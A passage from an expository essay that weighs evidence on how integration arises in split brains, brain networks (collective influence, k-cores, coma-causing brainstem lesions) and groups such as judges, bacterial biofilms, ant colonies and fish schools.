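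The other tasks are weaker evidence. NR did as well as BT with the blocks and nearly as well with the gestures, despite his complete cut, perhaps because he had practised similar exercises or because both his hemispheres have those skills. The object-naming result for NR also depends on the researchers' decision to set chance at 20%. They chose that figure because there were five objects, but it is right only if patients knew which five to expect. If chance were 10%, NR's three out of five would be well above chance (p of about 0.009), and he would no longer count as disconnected on that task.

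Many of the scores come from only a few trials, partly because the researchers stopped when patients became frustrated. Still, BT's record is hard to attribute to luck. The smaller bridges were intact in all four patients, so they alone can't explain why only he did well throughout.

### What the scans showed

Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025), in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, studied brain activity in patients from the same group. According to Petrova (2025), in *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication*, the team scanned six patients at rest and compared them with 100 healthy adults. In the four with complete cuts, functional connectivity between the hemispheres fell dramatically, and networks that normally span both sides were largely confined to one. The other two had partial cuts, one with about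 62% of the callosum left and the other, BT, with about 10%. Connectivity in both looked nearly identical to that of the healthy adults, even in networks that BT's remaining fibres should not have joined directly.

Functional connectivity is a slightly unreliable measure here, because two hemispheres that exchange no signals still hear the same scanner noise. In *Exogenously-driven interhemispheric functional synchrony in the split-brain*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2026) showed a film to eight patients, six of them with complete cuts, and reported widespread increases in coordination between the hemispheres compared with rest. Shared input probably doesn't explain BT's scans, though, because the patients with complete cuts also lay in the scanner at rest, and their hemispheres were far less coordinated than BT's.

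### Is there a critical number of fibres?

These results count against the idea that integration falls in proportion to the number of fibres cut. Going from 62% of the callosum to 10% made little visible difference, but losing the last 10% made a large one. Miller asks, in Fernandez, whether unified consciousness needs a critical number of fibres. Bekir and colleagues also suggest a threshold effect. An earlier patient, JKN, had some disconnection symptoms even though he kept part of his splenium, and they think the remnant may have been too small.

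That is a reasonable guess, but nobody in the new group falls between BT and zero. BT has about 25 million fibres if they are spread evenly along the callosum, and the critical number could be anything up to that. There may also be no critical number. The same three points would fit both the steepening claim and a curve that climbs quickly from zero and then levels off.

Bedside tests are bad at telling these possibilities apart. A number from one to five carries less than 3 bits of information, so BT's remaining fibres could lose most of their capacity before he began to make mistakes. Reaction times would be more sensitive. According to *Interhemispheric Integration after Callosotomy* (Westerhausen, 2022), healthy people press a button 2 to 4 milliseconds later when a flash reaches one hemisphere and the other controls the hand. Complete cuts generally lengthen this delay, but the studies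 of partial cuts cited there were less clear. Bekir and colleagues counted BT's correct answers and did not report this delay, so he may have a longer one that their tests missed.

The number of fibres may be the wrong control parameter. People born without a corpus callosum often have no disconnection syndrome. *Intact Bilateral Resting-State Networks in the Absence of the Corpus Callosum* compared eight such adults with eight controls and found equally strong coordination between matching regions of the two hemispheres. Their brains presumably developed other routes. A critical number would then apply only to people who grew up with a callosum and lost it, and it might differ if the surviving centimetre were at the front. Miller doesn't know whether a patient whose callosum was cut from the back would recover as BT did.

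BT's drop seizures, which make a person suddenly fall, declined by 98% after the operation, though LJ's declined by only 20% after a complete cut. BT's surgeon cut enough of the callosum to prevent nearly all of these seizures but left enough for his hemispheres to share information. The amount of callosum needed to spread seizures could therefore differ from the amount needed to share information.

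### Six years to adapt

Nobody tested BT until almost six years after his surgery. Bekir and colleagues describe an earlier patient who also kept only the splenium but had selective disconnections when tested within six months of surgery. So it is quite possible that BT was disconnected at first and that his brain reorganised itself around the remaining fibres. Miller's team found some unusual routing of networks from the front of BT's brain to the back, and Miller suspects that such changes happen within the first year.

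If he is right, BT's case shows how many fibres a brain needs to recover, which could be very different from how many it needs to stay united on the day of the operation. The interconnection hypothesis is about the second number. Scanning patients before partial cuts and repeatedly afterwards would help to separate the two. Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025) report in *Structure-function dependencies in large-scale networks* that they followed one callosotomy patient this way, from before surgery to six months after.

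BT's behaviour also doesn't show whether his experience is unified. He can describe what is presented on either side of him and respond to it with either hand. A single unified experience would explain this, but so would two well-connected streams of experience. Miller says the finding "could be direct evidence" that a unified consciousness needs only the back section of the callosum. That is too strong, because the finding is direct evidence only of what BT can do.

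Christof Koch went further at a March 2026 symposium, *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes*, where de Haan, Miller and Volz also spoke. He argued that the new patients support integrated information theory's prediction of a sudden split into two minds. The cases are certainly compatible with that prediction, but nobody has calculated Φ for any of the patients, and the theory did not predict how many fibres would be enough to prevent a split. If BT had turned out to be disconnected, the theory's supporters could have said that the split happens while slightly more fibres remain.

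### Whether a complete cut divides consciousness

All this assumes that cutting the whole callosum divides a mind. Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga's experiments in the 1960s persuaded many people that it does. Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) disputed this in *Split brain* after testing two patients with complete cuts. As expected, the patients could not compare things shown on opposite sides of the visual field. But they knew when something had appeared anywhere in it, and could indicate where it was and often what it was, whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or aloud. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation splits perception but leaves one conscious agent.

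Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018) replied in *Unifying control over the body* that the hemispheres may be passing each other hints, which they call cross-cueing. One hemisphere could signal an object's location to the other with a tiny movement of the eyes or face. One earlier patient, LB, could name digits from 2 to 9 flashed to his left, but took longer to name larger ones. He admitted that he counted silently until a number "stood out". Volz and colleagues add that either hemisphere can guide either hand in simple pointing tasks, and that pathways deeper in the brain may carry rough information about location.

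They also have positive evidence for two streams. Split-brain patients find a target in a display about twice as fast when the display is divided between the two sides, while healthy people get no benefit. This shows that the hemispheres can work in parallel, but not that both are conscious, because plenty of unconscious processing runs in parallel in an ordinary brain.

In their joint review *Split-Brain* (2020), de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, who included members of both camps, agreed that the evidence could not settle the matter. They proposed asking a patient to choose one of four options by imagining something, then using a scanner to read the choice from each hemisphere separately. If the hemispheres regularly chose differently, it would be hard to maintain that there was one agent. I would be more cautious about inferring two consciousnesses, because someone would still have to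 show that each agent feels anything. The researchers also took seriously the possibility that the answer is neither one nor two. Two subjects might share some experiences and not others, in which case unity could fade gradually as fibres are cut.

The newest evidence favours the classic view, at least about agency. At the 2026 symposium, Miller reported that some of the German patients showed no sign of unified control when they did a computerised version of Pinto's task with eye tracking. De Haan, who had worked with Pinto, still argued for one agent, based on the earlier patients. Both could be right about their own patients, who have had different amounts of time to adapt. But if Pinto and colleagues are right about experience, BT's remaining centimetre of callosum isn't what unites his consciousness, because people with no callosum also have a united consciousness.

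### Krista and Tatiana Hogan

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in British Columbia in 2006, are twins joined at the head. They had two brains from the start, linked by a bridge of tissue at the thalamus, which relays sensory signals.

In a 2011 article for the *New York Times Magazine*, Susan Dominus described what the twins' family and doctors had noticed. Krista liked ketchup, but Tatiana didn't and would try to scrape it off her own tongue when only Krista was eating it. When doctors covered one girl's eyes and flashed a light at her sister, electrodes on the first girl's scalp picked up a response. Yet the twins have different tastes and tempers, argue with each other, and each call themselves "I", so they seem to be two people who share some sensations.

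Very little of this has been formally tested. Most of what is known comes from relatives, journalists and documentary makers. The sisters have also spent every moment together, so they have had even more practice than LB at picking up cues. Nobody has published a count of the fibres in the bridge, so it can't be compared with BT's centimetre, and a link between two thalami may work differently from a link between two cortices. Running the crossed tests between the twins would be a good start. For example, researchers could put a spoon in Krista's hand, out of sight, and ask Tatiana to name it. Even a perfect score wouldn't show whether the twins share a single feeling of the spoon or each have their own.

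## Finding the nodes on which integration depends

BT lost about 90% of his corpus callosum, but his hemispheres still shared information. A much smaller injury, such as a stroke in one small part of the brainstem, can put a person in a coma. So the effect of an injury depends on which parts of a network it removes as well as how many, and researchers have tried to calculate which parts matter most.

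A critical node is one whose removal disproportionately damages a network's integration. To make this precise, researchers look for the smallest set of nodes whose removal breaks up the giant component. Del Ferraro, Moreno and colleagues (2018) point out in *Finding influential nodes for integration in brain networks using optimal percolation theory* that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Trying every set is impractical, because even a network of 100 nodes contains 16 billion sets of seven. Researchers therefore give each node a score, called a centrality, and remove nodes in order from the highest score down.

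### Four ways to score a node

The simplest score is a node's degree. Betweenness is the number of shortest paths between other nodes that run through the node. A node's k-core score is the largest k for which it belongs to the k-core, so it is high for nodes deep inside a densely connected group. Flaviano Morone and Hernán Makse introduced a fourth score, collective influence (CI), in 2015:

CI(i) = (k_i − 1) × the sum of (k_j − 1) over all nodes j at a chosen distance from i.

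Here k_i is the degree of node i, and distance is the number of steps along edges. A path from i to j can continue past i along any of i's other k_i − 1 edges, and past j along any of j's other k_j − 1 edges, so there are (k_i − 1)(k_j − 1) ways to extend it at both ends. A node with few edges can therefore score highly if its surroundings are well connected. The formula comes from the same reasoning about neighbours of neighbours as the threshold for random networks, so removing nodes with high CI should bring a network below its threshold quickly.

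Suppose a network of 31 nodes has a node X linked to three hubs, and each hub is also linked to nine end nodes that have no other connections. X has a degree of 3 and each hub has a degree of 10, so at distance 1, X has a CI of (3 − 1) × (9 + 9 + 9) = 54. A hub's neighbours are X, which contributes 3 − 1 = 2, and nine end nodes, which each contribute 1 − 1 = 0. A hub's CI is therefore (10 − 1) × 2 = 18.

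| | X | Each hub |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | 3 | 10 |
| k-core score | 1 | 1 |
| Betweenness (pairs of nodes) | 300 | 225 |
| CI at distance 1 | 54 | 18 |
| Largest cluster after removal | 10 nodes | 21 nodes |

Removing X does more damage than removing a hub, because it splits the network into three clusters of 10. X ranks highest by both betweenness and CI, while the hubs rank highest by degree. Every node has the same k-core score, because the network has no loops and repeatedly removing nodes with at most one connection eliminates them all.

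This example makes CI look slightly better than it is. At distance 2, X scores zero because every node two steps away is an end node, while each hub scores 9 × (9 + 9) = 162. So the ranking can depend on the chosen distance, and in a network this small, a distance of 2 already reaches the outermost nodes.

The best choice also depends on how many nodes one can remove. Removing all three hubs leaves 28 isolated nodes, whereas removing X and two hubs leaves a cluster of 10. So X is the best single node to remove but doesn't belong to the best set of three. The general problem is hard partly because adding the best node at each step doesn't always produce the best set. In practice, researchers remove the node with the highest CI, recalculate every score and repeat until the giant component is gone. The result is usually good but isn't guaranteed to be the best possible.

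### A memory network in rats

Del Ferraro and colleagues used these scores to predict which part of a rat's brain keeps a memory network connected. In six rats, they stimulated the main input to the hippocampus with rapid pulses. This strengthens the synapses there and is a standard laboratory model of how memories form. Before the pulses, a slower test stimulus activated only the hippocampus. Three hours after them, it also activated the prefrontal cortex and the nucleus accumbens, a small structure deep in the front of the brain that helps animals choose actions and learn from the results.

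The nodes were small cubes of tissue that responded to the test, and the edges represented functional connectivity, corrected for indirect links. In a representative animal, removing about 7% of the nodes in order of CI cut the modelled giant component to 5% of its original size. Removing 20% in order of degree cut it only to 80%, so the network lost only the removed hubs. Most hubs were in the hippocampus, where the stimulation entered. Most nodes with high CI were in the accumbens and had few connections, but they bridged the other areas. The result was much the same when the researchers estimated the direction of each connection. The model was bound to be somewhat fragile, though, because they had chosen the sparsest network that remained connected.

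They then tested the prediction in living animals, which few researchers in this field have done. They used a virus to make neurons in about one cubic millimetre of the accumbens sensitive to a drug that silences them. When the animals were given the drug, the rapid pulses still strengthened the response in the hippocampus, but the response did not spread to the prefrontal cortex, and the memory network did not form.

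The controls are impressive. Silencing part of the cortex that handles touch did not stop the network from forming. The network also formed after a toxin shut down the entire hippocampus on the side opposite the stimulation, although that hippocampus contained far more nodes than the spot in the accumbens. Silencing part of the prefrontal cortex removed that area from the network, but the hippocampus and accumbens still became linked. The main weakness is that the accumbens result comes from only three rats (four, according to the supplement).

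The experiment suggests that bridges mattered more than hubs, but it doesn't show that CI is the best score, because betweenness also picks out the accumbens. It's also unclear whether the model correctly explains why the accumbens mattered. The virus reached only about one or two nodes' worth of tissue, yet silencing that tissue stopped the whole network from forming, whereas removing the top 3% of nodes in the model still left a giant component a little under 40% of its original size.

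Del Ferraro and colleagues suggest that the accumbens may act as a gate. It could control dopamine release in the hippocampus and cortex through a chain of other areas, which would make synapses there easier to strengthen. In that case, the accumbens would allow the network to form without carrying many of its signals, and removing a node from a diagram would be the wrong way to model the drug's effect.

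The accumbens was also not critical at rest, when nodes with high CI were scattered across several areas, so whether a node is critical depends on what the brain is doing. The rats were under anaesthesia throughout. If they were unconscious, as seems likely, the hippocampus, accumbens and prefrontal cortex can become integrated in this sense without any experience.

### Where the innermost core lies

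*How the Brain Transitions from Conscious to Subliminal Perception* (Arese Lucini, Del Ferraro and colleagues, 2019) reports a result close to the opposite of the prediction that the innermost k-core separates seeing a word from missing it. Someone who thinks dense interconnection makes brain activity conscious might make that prediction.

They reanalysed scans of 15 people who had looked at four-letter words flashed for 30 milliseconds each. People saw the words when blank screens came before and after them, but not when masking images did. Everyone repeated the task five times, giving 75 recordings of responses to visible words. The researchers built a functional network from each recording and found its innermost core.

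The core lay mostly in the fusiform gyrus, which helps people recognise words, and in the left precentral gyrus, a motor area. Only these areas still responded when people failed to see the words. The areas that stopped responding were mostly on the network's periphery.

Arese Lucini and colleagues explain this with a model in which an area stays active only if enough of its neighbours are active. As the interactions weaken, each area needs more active neighbours, so the outer layers shut down first and the innermost core last. They conclude that the core belongs to the unconscious part of the brain.

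That conclusion is too strong, because an area that can respond without awareness may still contribute to the experience when awareness is present. Also, only about a third of the nodes that responded to unseen words (112 of 340) were consistently in the core. The researchers did not build a network for the unseen words because the signals were weaker and noisier, so we don't know whether the areas that still responded remained tightly connected to one another.

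A simpler explanation is also possible. Activity in areas that respond strongly to flashing words will rise and fall together even if the areas exchange no signals, which would put them in the core. These areas are also the most likely to keep responding when masks weaken the signal. Still, the finding is awkward for anyone who wants to locate consciousness by looking for the densest part of a functional network.

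The location of the innermost core varies from person to person. In *Characteristic functional cores revealed by hyperbolic disc embedding and k-core percolation*, Whi, Huh and colleagues (2022) examined 30 healthy people at rest. Visual areas dominated the core in some people, and the default mode network (a group of areas that is active when the mind wanders) dominated it in others. In others still, the core was widely distributed. The core also included members that weren't hubs. In one person, its members had between 260 and 1,088 connections each. This variation doesn't rule out a link between the core and experience, because people resting in a scanner may be thinking about very different things. But it makes it hard to use the core to identify tissue that every conscious brain needs.

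K-cores also don't account for the direction of influence, a serious omission if consciousness depends on reentry. In *Association of Bidirectional Network Cores in the Brain with Perceptual Awareness*, Taguchi, Kitazono and colleagues (2025) looked for cores whose members influence one another in both directions. From scans of 352 people, they estimated how much the past activity of each of 232 brain regions helped predict the activity of every other region.

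The connection between two parts of a network is scored by adding up the influence in each direction and taking the smaller total. If the totals are 3 and 1, the connection scores 1, and if the influence runs only one way, it scores zero. The strength of a group of regions is the lowest score among all the ways to divide the group in two. A group counts as a core if it is stronger than every larger group that contains it. The search for the weakest division is similar to IIT's search for the weakest cut, but it relies on statistical prediction instead of interventions, and a computer can do it exactly for the whole network.

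Averaged over rest and seven tasks, the strongest cores were in the cortex, especially in areas for vision, touch and movement. Deeper structures such as the thalamus and hippocampus had much weaker two-way connections.

Taguchi and colleagues compared their map with an earlier study of epilepsy patients, in which doctors stimulated the surface of the brain with electrodes and asked patients whether they noticed any change. Patients tended to notice a change more often when the stimulated region belonged to a stronger core (r = 0.462). But the comparison had only 17 data points, one for each subdivision of the cortex, and the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.074 to 0.755 (p = 0.086). The researchers acknowledge that the correlation is not statistically robust.

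It also provides almost no evidence that two-way influence in particular matters. When the researchers ignored direction, the correlation was 0.419, and when they just added up the strength of each region's connections, it was 0.387. With 17 data points, these differences could easily be due to chance. Stimulating a motor area can also make a limb move, and the patient may report the movement rather than a direct effect on experience.

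Both studies found cores that included visual and motor areas. Arese Lucini and colleagues took this as evidence that the core is unconscious, while Taguchi and colleagues took it as a hint that the core supports conscious perception. The core's location evidently isn't enough to determine what it does. Injuries provide better evidence because they show what happens when part of the network is missing.

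### Brainstem injuries that cause coma

Fischer (2016), in *A human brain network derived from coma-causing brainstem lesions*, compared 12 brainstem injuries that had caused coma with 24 that had not. The injuries that caused coma tended to affect a small area in the upper pons called the pontine tegmentum. Ten of the 12 involved this area, compared with one of the other 24, according to Neuroscience News' *Insight Into the ‘Seat of Human Consciousness’*.

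In healthy people, activity in this area correlated with activity in two parts of the cortex, the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate. The connection between those two was weaker in patients with disorders of consciousness. That may be part of why the patients were unconscious, or just another result of their injuries.

According to *A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness* (Grady, Boes and Geerling, 2022), the upper brainstem is the only place in the nervous system where a single focal injury can cause coma. Rats that had lost nearly all of the thalamus still spent normal amounts of time asleep and awake, even though the thalamus looks like a better candidate on a wiring diagram because it relays so many signals to the cortex.

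There seems to be no equivalent site in the cortex. In *Cortical lesions causing loss of consciousness are anticorrelated with the dorsal brainstem*, Snider, Hsu and colleagues (2020) studied 171 American veterans who had survived penetrating head wounds in Vietnam. Of these, 91 had lost consciousness for less than a day and 16 for longer. Larger wounds were more likely to cause unconsciousness, as were wounds on the left side, but no single location was significantly associated with it. With so few cases of prolonged unconsciousness, the researchers could have missed such a location. But we would expect this result if the cortex has many alternative routes for its signals.

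Snider and colleagues did find that veterans were more likely to have lost consciousness if the wound was in an area whose activity, in 1,000 healthy people, tended to fall when activity in the coma site in the brainstem rose. This suggests that some cortical injuries affect the same system as brainstem injuries. It is hard to say how, though, because a negative correlation doesn't show that either area influences the other, and the correlations weren't measured in the veterans.

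The coma site is a problem for any version of the interconnection hypothesis that only counts connections. An injury there can spare nearly all the cortex's neurons and the fibres that join them. Those fibres don't pass through the pons, so the cortex keeps its giant component. A search for the nodes that hold the cortical network together would therefore miss one of the few places where a small injury reliably causes unconsciousness.

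Agency may depend on still other nodes. Grady and colleagues describe experiments in which damage to one part of the midbrain left cats almost motionless, while damage to nearby tissue left some cats awake as little as 8% of the time. A cat that doesn't move may still feel things, so a node can be critical for agency but not for sentience.

### Switches and constituents

The coma site also illustrates the main objection to using critical nodes to find out what is conscious. If removing a node abolishes consciousness, the node might be a constituent, whose own activity is part of the experience, or a switch, which keeps other parts of the brain in a state where they can produce experience. A power supply is like a switch in this sense, because a computer stops calculating without it even though it does none of the calculating.

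Neurologists traditionally distinguish arousal, which the brainstem regulates, from awareness, which they attribute to the cortex. On this view, the coma site is a switch, and animal experiments give this some support. In the 1930s, Frédéric Bremer cut through the midbrains of cats, and their EEGs began to show the slow waves of sleep. Later researchers found that some animals with such cuts regained a wake-like EEG over the next month, although the cut was permanent. In comatose cats with the same kind of cut, electrically stimulating the basal forebrain, above the cut, also made the EEG more wake-like.

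So the front of the brain can apparently return to a waking pattern without its usual input from the brainstem, as we would expect if the brainstem were a switch. But the evidence concerns electrical activity, and nobody knows whether those cats experienced anything.

The switch probably has several parts. *Advances in understanding and treating disorders of consciousness caused by brainstem injury* describes coma as resulting from combined injuries to a network of arousal centres. In rats recovering from coma after a brainstem stroke, connections between these centres and structures such as the thalamus and accumbens grew stronger. Researchers still don't know which neurons are responsible. Grady and colleagues report that no single type of neuron tested so far has proved necessary for wakefulness, and that other scientists have destroyed a leading candidate area on both sides of the brain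 without reporting coma.

To distinguish a switch from a constituent, researchers could silence the node and replace its output with a signal that carries no detailed information, such as a steady electrical pulse applied further along the pathway. If the node is only a switch, consciousness should return with nothing missing. If consciousness returns but part of the experience is missing or different, the node was probably a constituent. If consciousness doesn't return, the test is inconclusive, because the replacement signal might have been inadequate.

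The experiments on cats with severed midbrains covered roughly the first half of this. The second half would require subjects that can indicate what they experience. Researchers could train monkeys to press one button when they see a faint shape and another when they don't, then temporarily silence the coma site while stimulating the basal forebrain. If the monkeys woke up and could still detect the same shapes, the site would very likely be a switch, at least for vision. This would be difficult, partly because damage in this region can also disrupt breathing. In one experiment that Grady and colleagues describe, cats initially took only two or three breaths a minute.

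The test would work less well for some nodes. A single visual neuron might be a constituent, but losing it would make no difference that anyone could report. A node that controls alertness might be both a switch and a constituent, because feeling drowsy or alert is part of experience. These limits matter particularly for sentience, since an animal could pass every visual test while its feelings of comfort or distress had changed completely. The monkeys would therefore need tests of what they seek and avoid as well as what they see.

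Testing whether the accumbens is a switch for the rats' memory network would be easier, because it requires no report of experience. Researchers could silence the accumbens again, release dopamine directly into the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex, and see whether the network forms. If it did, the accumbens would be a switch, and the researchers who used percolation theory would have found the right place partly by luck.

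## When connected parts begin to act as one agent

Agency is easier to test for in groups than sentience, because anyone can watch what a group does. The test still needs a criterion, because people say that a flock "decides" to turn or that a market "wants" lower interest rates, usually without meaning that there is an agent besides the birds or the traders.

### Three criteria

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, set three conditions for agency. The first is individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, without needing an observer to do so. A desk with its lamp, pen and computer doesn't qualify, because only the person who works there treats them as a unit. The second is interactional asymmetry, which means that the system sometimes changes how it and its surroundings affect each other. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who slips off it fall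 in much the same way, but only the diver brought the fall about. The third is normativity. An agent regulates what it does by its own norms or goals and can fail to meet them, whereas a planet can't fail to follow the law of gravity.

An agent must meet all three conditions. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and produces her own tremors, but the tremors serve no norm of hers. A kitten warmed by its mother has its need met, but not by its own action. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions, and it is close to the model Barandiaran and colleagues have in mind, a system that keeps rebuilding itself and would fall apart if it stopped. A chess program would probably fail, since its programmers chose its goal and winning does nothing to keep it in existence. However, Tomczyk notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that the conditions don't mention life, and argues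 that this approach, unlike one based on intentions, can establish agency in groups and in systems that combine people with machines.

On this account, a threshold would be the point where the parts start to maintain one another as a unit. Extra connections matter only if they help the parts do this.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's criterion is much more permissive. He counts anything as having beliefs and desires if we can predict its behavior reliably and in detail by taking what he calls the intentional stance, which means working out what it ought to believe and want in its circumstances and assuming it will act rationally. He considered the objection that a lectern would qualify, since it reliably stays put as if it wanted to, and replied that attributing wants to it predicts nothing we didn't already know. A colony would cross the threshold when "it is looking for food" predicts more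 than we could learn by tracking individual ants with the same effort. The threshold depends on how good we are at tracking ants, so it is unlikely to be sharp.

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group is an agent only if it has its own representations of how things are, its own motivations, and the capacity to act on both fairly rationally. This is hard even for a committee of sensible people. Suppose three judges agree that a defendant is liable only if a contract was valid and she did what it forbade.

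| | Valid contract? | Did what it forbade? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge B | yes | no | no |
| Judge C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The court contradicts itself even though each judge is consistent. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that, for linked questions like these, any rule that gives members equal weight and handles every question in the same way will produce a contradiction for some combination of consistent views. The court can avoid this by voting on the first two questions and deriving the third. It then finds the defendant liable, although two of its three members think she isn't. This is one reason List and Pettit think a group's judgements can be its own.

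Adding judges would make contradictions more common. If each judge is equally likely to hold any of the four possible combinations of views on the first two questions, a court of three contradicts itself 6 times in 64, or about 9% of the time, and this approaches 25% as the court grows. Discussion might help if it changed the judges' minds, but the procedure is what guarantees consistency. So for List and Pettit, a group crosses the threshold when it adopts a suitable decision rule.

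### Bacteria at a percolation threshold

Biofilms of the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* are the best example of a living group near a measured percolation threshold. As a biofilm grows, cells at its edge take most of the food and those in the interior starve. A starving cell releases potassium, which makes it harder for its neighbours to take up the nutrient glutamate, so they release potassium too. When this chain reaction reaches the edge, the cells there stop growing and more food reaches the interior. The interior cells then recover and stop releasing potassium, and the edge starts growing again.

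Only some cells relay the signal. In *Signal Percolation within a Bacterial Community*, Larkin, Zhai and colleagues (2018) grew films with regions one cell thick, where a cell typically has six neighbours, and modelled them as a grid. The model predicted that a cluster of signalling cells would span the film once 45% of cells were signalling. A dye that reveals a cell's electrical state showed that 43% of nearly 15,000 cells were signalling, give or take 2 points. Larger clusters were rarer, following a power law with an exponent of about 2, close to the 2.05 predicted by theory.

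The match is slightly less impressive than it looks. The threshold for an infinite grid of this kind is exactly 50%, so the prediction of 45% depends on the size of the film in the model. The model also places signalling cells at random, whereas *Statistics of correlated percolation in a bacterial community* found that neighbouring cells tend to be alike in whether they signal. This clumping lowers the threshold, so a normal film may be a little above it.

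Larkin and colleagues then deleted genes to change the fraction of cells that signalled, and tested whether the signal could still travel about 25 cell lengths.

| Film | Share signalling | Length of pulse | Signal gets across? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *trkA* deleted | 13% | 31 minutes | no |
| Normal | 43% | 18 minutes | yes |
| *ktrA* deleted | 48% | 46 minutes | yes |
| *sinR* deleted | 74% | 34 minutes | yes |

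These results fit a threshold at 45% but would fit one at 20% equally well because no film fell between 13% and 43%. The sudden rise between those figures comes from the model.

The growth lost to signalling is more informative about the hypothesis. A cell grows more slowly while it signals, so Larkin and colleagues measured a film's lost growth as the share of signalling cells multiplied by the length of the pulse. The result is about 8 for the normal film and 25 for the one without *sinR*, which loses three times as much growth to get the same signal across. Some of the difference is due to its longer pulses, but even with normal pulses it would lose 1.7 times as much. Once a signal can cross the film, further signalling cells reduce growth and add almost no benefit. If natural selection has tuned these films, it has apparently given them about as much connection as they need.

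The film arguably counts as an agent by Barandiaran's standard. Its cells produce the material that holds it together, and it alters its consumption in a way that keeps its interior alive. According to *An agent-based model of metabolic signaling oscillations in Bacillus subtilis biofilms*, some researchers regard such films as a transition between single-celled and multicellular life. But percolation explains only how the signal reaches the edge. The interior benefits because edge cells respond to the signal by growing less. If they grew faster instead, the interior could starve even with the same spanning cluster.

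### How many ants make a trail

An ant that finds food can lay a pheromone trail for others to follow, but the trail evaporates unless enough ants keep renewing it. In *Phase transition between disordered and ordered foraging in Pharaoh's ants* (2001), Beekman, Sumpter and Ratnieks varied the size of laboratory colonies that had a sugar-solution feeder half a metre from the nest. Small colonies foraged in a disorganised way, but colonies of several hundred workers or more followed trails.

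Their model shows why. If a colony has n ants and x of them are on the trail, x changes at the rate

a(n − x) + bx(n − x) − sx/(s + x).

The first term represents ants that find the food by themselves, and the second represents ants that follow the trail to it. The third represents ants that lose the trail, and it levels off at s because a busy trail is easier to follow. With the illustrative values a = 0.0045, b = 0.00015 and s = 10, a colony of 400 settles with two or three ants on the trail, and a colony of 1,000 settles with about 930. A colony of 600 has two stable states, one with about 4 ants on the trail and one with about 470, and it reaches the second only if it starts with more than about 86 on the trail. The change from few ants on the trail to many is therefore abrupt and depends on the colony's history, as in the freezing of water.

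If the food is easier to find, so that a is 0.021, the abrupt change disappears. The number of ants on the trail still rises steeply with colony size, from about 20 in a colony of 300 to about 85 in a colony of 350 and about 225 in a colony of 400, but the rise is continuous. Beekman and colleagues reported abrupt, history-dependent switching when food was hard to find. The same ants, communicating in the same way, can therefore fit either the jump claim or the steepening claim, depending on how hard the food is to find.

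Ant colonies have no single critical size either. In the model in *Recruitment Strategies and Colony Size in Ants*, each method of recruiting nestmates has its own minimum colony size. As colonies grow, they move from solitary foraging to scent trails, sometimes first using methods in which one ant leads others to the food. *The modelling cycle for collective animal behaviour* describes how foraging also changes with traffic when a forked bridge leads to two food sources. When few ants leave the nest, they choose branches at random. When more leave, a trail forms to one source, and when still more leave, crowding at the food produces a second trail.

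A trail usually helps the colony get food, but ants will also follow one that leads nowhere. Army ants that lose contact with the rest of their colony sometimes follow one another in a circle until they die of exhaustion. The circling ants are highly coordinated, and each responds to the ants in front of it exactly as it would on a useful trail.

Ants that carry a large item together provide some evidence for a peak in responsiveness. Every ant pulls on the same load, so each feels the effect of all the others, and the coupling grows with the size of the group. *Maximal response to a mechanical leader at critical group size in ant collectives* describes a small robot that nudged the load towards the nest with the force of two or three ants. Groups responded most strongly near the size at which their movement changes from disordered to ordered. Responsiveness matters for agency because a group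 that can't respond to an ant who knows the way will struggle to get round an obstacle. But it is only one part of agency, since a responsive group could also be easy to steer in the wrong direction.

### Three fish and four fish

In *Finding continuity and discontinuity in fish schools via integrated information theory*, Niizato, Sakamoto and colleagues (2020) calculated Φ for schools of two to five young ayu, a Japanese river fish. Φ is integrated information theory's measure of how far a whole exceeds its parts. They filmed 13 schools in a shallow tank for 10 to 15 minutes each. A fish counted as "on" if another fish was within a certain distance and in its field of view. Because nobody knows the right cutoffs, they tried many. The table gives average Φ with a blind spot of a tenth of a circle and with none.

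| Fish in school | With blind spot | Without blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.176 |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.112 |
| 4 | 0.517 | 0.124 |
| 5 | 1.470 | 0.391 |

Including the blind spot lowers Φ in schools of two or three fish but raises it in schools of four or five. Niizato and colleagues call this reversal a discontinuity, and simpler measures of shared information did not show it. They connect it to leadership. In the larger schools, when exactly one fish was off, that fish was at the front 82% to 96% of the time for most of the blind spots they tried.

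The leadership result follows almost directly from the definitions. The fish at the front has all the others behind it, in its blind spot, so it is the most likely to be off. Φ also seems to reflect something other than interaction. When the researchers simulated fish that had no influence on one another, Φ was still above zero and grew with the number of fish. One reason is that if one fish is close to a second, the second is also close to the first, so their states are linked even when they swim independently.

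The paper is also inconsistent about whether simulated fish that do interact show the break between three and four. They don't according to its results section, but they do according to its discussion. Even a well-established jump in Φ would be a change in integration rather than agency. It would be more relevant to test whether four fish can escape a predator or find food in some way that three can't.

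### Cells cut off from the network

Gap junctions are channels that join the insides of neighbouring cells and let ions and small molecules through. In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019), the biologist Michael Levin argues that a cell can treat a signal arriving at its surface as information about a neighbour, but can't distinguish a signal that comes through a gap junction from one of its own. Cells that share enough signals this way no longer have separate interests, and they begin to pursue goals on the scale of an organ, such as building a limb of the right size. On Levin's account, a cell in the body becomes cancerous when it loses its junctions and goes back to the goals of a single-celled organism, which are to feed, divide and move somewhere better.

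The experiments support the idea that tissues have something like goals. Laura Vandenberg, Dany Adams and Levin reported in 2012 that tadpoles whose eyes and jaws started out in the wrong places often developed fairly normal faces. The organs adjusted by moving along unusual routes until they were roughly where they should be. Gap junctions also help determine what the goal is. Levin's group soaked pieces of flatworm in octanol, a chemical that blocks the junctions, and about a quarter grew a head at each end. When the researchers later cut the two-headed worms again in plain water, the worms grew two heads again, although nobody had altered their genes.

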